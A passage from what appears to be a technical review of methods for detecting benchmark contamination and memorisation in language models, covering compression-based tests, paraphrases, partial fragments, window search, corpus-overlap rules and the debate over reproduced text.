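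The controls would need the same number of rewordings, written in the same way, because the best of several scores is high even for clean items. If savings on clean rewordings were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 bits, the largest of ten would average 23 bits above the mean. The investigator is also unlikely to guess the wording in the training text. A question with two possible phrasings at each of only ten places has 1,024 versions, and ten attempts would cover about 1% of them. A close guess might still share enough phrases with the training text to produce some saving.

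*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tested the reverse case, in which a medical model had trained on the exact texts and was scored on paraphrases of them. The AUC was 54.0% for the paraphrases and 53.9% for the exact texts. Both are so close to chance that little can be learned from the comparison about whether rewording removes the signal.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on an item's original wording with its accuracy on a paraphrase. Higher accuracy on the original suggests that the model memorised the wording. A model that had learned the solution from a different paraphrase would do about equally well on both versions, so this comparison would not detect the contamination.

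Scoring only the answer, given the question, avoids having to guess the wording. Chang's results suggest that the reduction in the answer's code length can persist even when the phrasing changes completely. The baseline is difficult to establish because it requires a reference model with the same knowledge and skill but no exposure to the item in any form, plus unseen questions of equal difficulty as controls. Without these, a short code for "Ada Brekke" could mean that the model had read a paraphrase of the question or an ordinary article about the museum. A short code for a wrong answer in the benchmark's key would be better evidence, because skill would not lead a model to that answer.

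Another check compares a model's accuracy on two related benchmarks instead of measuring code length. If training on leaked items raised the model's MuSR score but not its score on similar stories from another source, the gap could reveal the leak. Spiesberger's group recommend reporting such a control benchmark, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. Because one benchmark may be harder than the other, the gap should be compared with the usual relation between the two scores in clean models of similar ability.

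Their own controls show how hard this is. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, but guessing would score about 24%. A flat score so close to chance is weak evidence that reasoning had not improved. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on its control, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so comparing MBPP with HumanEval would have hidden much of the exposure.

CoDeC, the test that adds other items as context, may also respond to paraphrases. Zawalski and colleagues count them among the related content that can raise a model's CoDeC score. The baseline for the test would have to come from models trained on similar material but not on the benchmark or its rewordings.

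### Contamination or legitimate learning

Learning from a semantic duplicate can be legitimate. A translation of MMLU's test set can only be made from the test set, but a tutorial on flattening nested lists would exist without MBPP, and a programmer who had read it could fairly use it in an exam. The definition that Spiesberger's group uses covers both cases. The gain on HumanEval suggests that the model learned some programming skill from the MBPP duplicates that was useful beyond MBPP.

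The group acknowledge a broader objection, that developers may want training to cover every common task. A model could then be useful even if it only generalised to close variants of what it had seen. They reply that developers should disclose when test tasks are not new, and that covering familiar tasks very well may still differ from handling unfamiliar ones.

Both positions are reasonable because people use scores for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict how a model will do on more MuSR-style stories can use the higher score as it is, since scores rose as much on unseen stories as on seen ones. Someone who reads it as a measure of general reasoning would be misled if the improvement were limited to MuSR. Either way, a short code for the answer does not show whether the model saw a leaked translation or an independent exercise. Better compression of arbitrary details found only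 in the benchmark, such as the gardener item's wrong options, would be evidence of a leak.

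## Items seen only in part

Training data can contain only part of a benchmark item, such as the question without its answer or a sentence quoted on another website. The model then compresses the item better only where it overlaps the training text. This difference can be hard to detect in the compressed length of the whole item, but scoring short stretches separately can reveal it.

### What each kind of exposure does to the code

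| Training data contained | Effect on the item's code |
|---|---|
| The question without the answer | The question gets shorter, and so do any options copied with it. The answer does not. |
| The source passage without the question | The passage gets shorter. The question and answer change little. |
| An excerpt | The excerpt gets shorter, except for its first few tokens. |
| The same words in a different layout | The words get shorter. Labels, symbols and line breaks do not. |
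| A document cut in two at the end of a training sequence | Both halves get shorter, except just after the cut. |

The test works almost as well when a model has seen an item without its answer. The question and options of the gardener item account for 148 of its 150 bits, so a model can save nearly as many bits without having seen the answer. *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to sort the items that overlapped heavily with its corpora. The question appeared without the answer for 10.9% of these items in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, and for 30.2% in a web crawl from early 2025, so a model could not memorise the answers from those pages.

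Source passages can make a benchmark look more contaminated than it is. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, had the highest rate of heavy overlap with DCLM-baseline, at 40.1%. But the search, like Li's perplexity comparison, covered only the passages, which come from Wikipedia. An investigator can avoid this problem by giving the model the passage as context and counting only the bits needed to encode the question and answer.

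The first tokens of a memorised excerpt still take many bits to encode because the model needs a few words of context to identify the passage. A change of layout also raises the number of bits briefly. One MMLU question about credit periods numbers its options from 0 to 3, while a web page that *Infini-gram mini* found labels them A to D. A model that had memorised the page would probably predict the wrong label for each option, then need fewer bits again for the words that follow.

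Developers usually join training documents end to end and divide the result into sequences of fixed length, which can cut an item in two. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a cut falls inside a 60-token item about 1.4% of the time and inside a 2,000-token passage about half the time. When an item is cut, the model trains on the second part without the first as context, so it has less chance to learn how the two connect.

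### Finding a fragment with windows

Suppose the training data contained 40 tokens of a 200-token item, and the tested model saves 1.5 bits on each of them compared with the reference model. The total saving is 60 bits, but the average over the item is 0.3 bits per token. A slightly better model could save that much on every token without having memorised anything. The other 160 tokens can also reduce the total. If the tested model needs 0.2 bits more than the reference model on each of them, the saving falls from 60 bits to 28.

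Even if those 160 tokens save nothing on average, they add random variation. Suppose that tokens vary independently and that the saving on a clean stretch of 60 tokens has a standard deviation of 15 bits. The standard deviation is then about 27 bits for the whole item but only 12 bits for a 40-token stretch. An investigator can therefore slide a 40-token window along the item and record the largest saving.

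An item of n tokens has n − w + 1 windows of width w, so this one has 161. The table shows how the width affects the result. Its last column is the chance of such a saving in one clean window times the number of windows, which is an upper limit on the chance of finding one anywhere in a clean item.

| Window width | Windows | Bits saved in the best window | Standard deviation in bits | Chance in a clean item |
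|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 181 | 30 | 8.7 | at most 4.8% |
| 40 tokens | 161 | 60 | 12.2 | at most 0.008% |
| 80 tokens | 121 | 60 | 17.3 | at most 3.2% |
| Whole item | 1 | 60 | 27.4 | 1.4% |

If a model has memorised only a fragment of an item, the compression saving is much stronger evidence of memorisation when measured over a window that matches the fragment than over the whole item. But a window half or twice as long as the fragment gives weaker evidence than the whole item does.

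Searching for the best window requires a higher threshold, because the best of 161 windows will score well even in a clean item. If the true distribution of the text were known, adding log2(161), or about 7.3 bits, would be enough. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 6.6 bits to 13.9, still far below 60. Trying every width as well as every position would mean testing 20,100 stretches and adding 14.3 bits instead.

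For natural text, the investigator has to calibrate the search with controls. The investigator scores each control by its best window, and the conformal test then ranks the suspected item's best window among these. Searching many windows affects the controls' scores in the same way as the item's, provided that the controls are as long as the item and the investigator tries the same widths on them.

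A window that passes the threshold shows only roughly where the fragment is. When Cooper and colleagues scanned books, they counted a character as memorised if it fell in any 50-token window above the threshold. With 40-token windows and a threshold of 40 bits, that rule would mark up to 66 tokens of the example item, because a window with only 27 seen tokens would pass.

*Win-k* (2025) averages the log-probabilities in each window and keeps the windows with the lowest averages. This reduces the influence of single surprising words, but in a partly seen item the lowest-scoring windows are mostly in the unseen text. Min-K% has the same weakness, so both tests could miss the seen fragment.

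*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, assuming that training leaves a signal at only some positions. Its score for each window width uses the sign of the difference between the two models' losses. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses signs, for models that fill in masked words, to reduce the influence of a few extreme tokens. Signs suit weak traces scattered through a text better than a single fragment, because a window that saves 60 bits counts no more than one that saves 1 bit.

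### Stock phrases and quotations

The best window may contain text that the model learned from a source other than the benchmark. *Train Once, Answer All* looked for passages that a partly trained OLMo model could complete word for word, and many were software licences and other boilerplate. A programming item could show a large saving just because it includes a licence notice, and a reading passage could show one just because it quotes a famous poem, as one of Cooper's control books does.

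Ordinary wording can match by chance. *Infini-gram mini* matched the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" to a line in an unrelated dialogue. Singh and colleagues found that arithmetic problems share meaningless snippets, such as "a mosaic with chips of", with the training data.

A reference model partly solves this problem, since a widely used phrase has a short code under both models. It does not help if only the tested model has memorised a quotation. Specialist vocabulary causes a similar error. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* notes that the largest drops in loss often come from learning the terms of a field rather than memorising one text.

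The investigator has to read the fragment and search for an earlier source. If one exists, a fair comparison excludes the quoted text, scores the rest of the item, and treats the controls the same way. A fragment such as "Frost kills 84 of the bulbs" is much better evidence that the model saw part of the item, because that detail probably appears only in the benchmark or copies of it.

### Membership as a matter of degree

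Suppose the training data includes a web page that contains "sells the surviving flowers in bunches of 8" and nothing else from the gardener item. Whether the item counts as part of the training data depends on the definition of membership. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) studies a common definition, under which a text is a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with the training data. The gardener item would be a member if n were 5 but not if n were 20.

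Cooper's group instead choose a length and a tolerance. A text is a member if the training data contain a sequence of the same length that differs from it by no more than the tolerance, for example five token edits. The 60-token item would not be a member under this definition, but the eight-word phrase on its own would be.

The number of bits saved varies continuously, so it needs no such cut-off. However, it measures how much of the item the model memorised rather than how much of it was in the training data.

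Partial overlap also makes controls harder to choose. A control can differ from every training text by more than the tolerance and still share a 40-token passage with one of them. That passage hardly affects the control's total, but it could be the control's best window and raise the threshold for every item.

### Overlap rules in corpus searches

Investigators who can search the corpus also have to decide how much overlap counts as contamination. For each item, *Infini-gram mini* takes every 50-character stretch that starts at the beginning of a word and calculates the share that appear in the corpus. Using the same thresholds as Llama 2's developers, it labels an item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

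These bands are sensitive to small edits. The gardener question has 26 such stretches. If a website's copy changes 84 bulbs to 90, the ten stretches that contain the number no longer match, and the share falls to 62%. The question is then classed as suspicious instead of dirty, although a model that memorised the copy could save bits on almost all the other words. The opposite error is also possible, because the matching stretches can come from different documents.

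Singh and colleagues compared four overlap rules by how well each predicted inflated scores. They estimated each rule's effect by comparing scores on the whole benchmark with scores on the unflagged items, and checked whether that effect was statistically significant. They used seven models from the first Llama series and the Pythia family on 13 benchmarks, which gives 91 model-benchmark combinations.

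| Rule | Earlier use | Share that the rule calculates | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token match | GPT-3 | Tokens inside any matching run | 36 |
| N-gram match | PaLM | Runs of n tokens that match | 37 |
| Token extend | Llama 2 | Tokens inside matches, with a few mismatches allowed | 33 |
| Longest match | None | Tokens inside the longest single match | 54 |

The longest-match rule worked best overall and was the only one to show an effect on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. It counts only one continuous run, so it doesn't add up short phrases from unrelated documents. It did worse than the other rules on HellaSwag and, to a lesser extent, on PIQA. In both benchmarks, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, so scattered matches may have made the right answer more probable.

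The rule missed items on which the models did better when it required matching runs of more than eight tokens or ignored runs that appeared only once in the corpus. On PIQA, raising the minimum run from eight tokens to ten cut the share of items with any match from 67.9% to 33.8%. Allowing up to five mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because it hardly changed the rule's ranking of the items.

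The best thresholds were low, at about 8% of an item's tokens on MMLU and 10% to 12% on GSM8K for the Llama models. *Infini-gram mini* could classify many items with so little overlap as clean. In one GSM8K problem about toy wheels, the longest match was little more than "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones did not, but this could easily be chance.

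These comparisons do not prove that the overlap raised the scores, because the group chose each threshold to make the effect as clear as possible and the flagged items may have been easier. The group also did not test which rule best predicts bits saved. The longest match is a plausible candidate, since a long continuous run gives a model the context it needs to predict the next token. But an edited copy can be easy to compress even when its longest match is short.

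### The dispute over reproduced text

Liu's group tested whether a model that writes out a long text exactly must have had that text in its training data, by removing texts and training again. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000 documents.

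The group deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they instead deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1%. They took a random selection of the sequences that a model could still complete after deletion and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. The sequences still completed after the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

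In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues made models complete new texts without showing them an intact copy. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on damaged versions of texts about 250 tokens long, including a recent blog post. When random tokens replaced about half the text in each version, even the smallest model learned to complete the original word for word. Randomly switching the case of letters, which changes the tokens, generally worked too.

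Fragments were much less effective. When each version contained only 25-token pieces of the text among random tokens, the models mostly failed to complete it, and only some succeeded with 100-token pieces. The pieces may still have lowered the code length. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, 20-token pieces scattered through the data affected detection about half as much as an exact copy did, so a model can probably save bits on fragments it cannot join together.

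Morris and colleagues also questioned whether reproducing a sequence shows that a model memorised it. They trained models on deduplicated web text, then gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token sequences and checked whether they produced the rest. With very small training sets, the models reproduced every training sequence. As the sets grew, the reproduction rate fell until it almost equalled the rate for 10,000 unseen sequences. They concluded that generalisation explains all successful reproduction when a deduplicated training set is large enough.

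Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as non-members. Under their definition those sequences are members, so completing them is evidence of memorisation, not a counterexample. They also say it is "too strong" to conclude that reproduction is unreliable evidence, because a negative result for one procedure does not apply to another that sets its threshold with matched controls.

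The reply fits Liu's results well, but Liu and colleagues largely agree with it. They found the near-duplicates and blamed the n-gram definition of membership for missing them. Both groups accept that the models had seen something very close to most of the text they completed. A large saving in code length can therefore show exposure to an item or a close variant, but not that the exact string was in the data. That is usually enough for a contamination test. Sensitivity to close variants also gives code length an advantage over a corpus search, because a developer who trained on damaged copies could evade an overlap filter while the model still learned to encode the original item in fewer bits.

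Near-duplicates are only a partial answer to Morris's result. If some unseen sequences had near-duplicates in the training data, the model reproduced some of them partly through memorisation rather than generalisation. But when a model reproduces seen and unseen sequences equally often, reproducing a sequence is still no evidence that it was in the data. Like the group's scaling law, the result may not hold for an item with many copies in the data.

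Morris's group also found that, in every case, raw loss separated members from non-members better than reproduction did. In some cases, the loss test scored 0.97 (guessing scores 0.5) even though the models reproduced none of the training sequences. This agrees with the Hubble and LiRA results, in which training texts became detectable well before the models could reproduce them.
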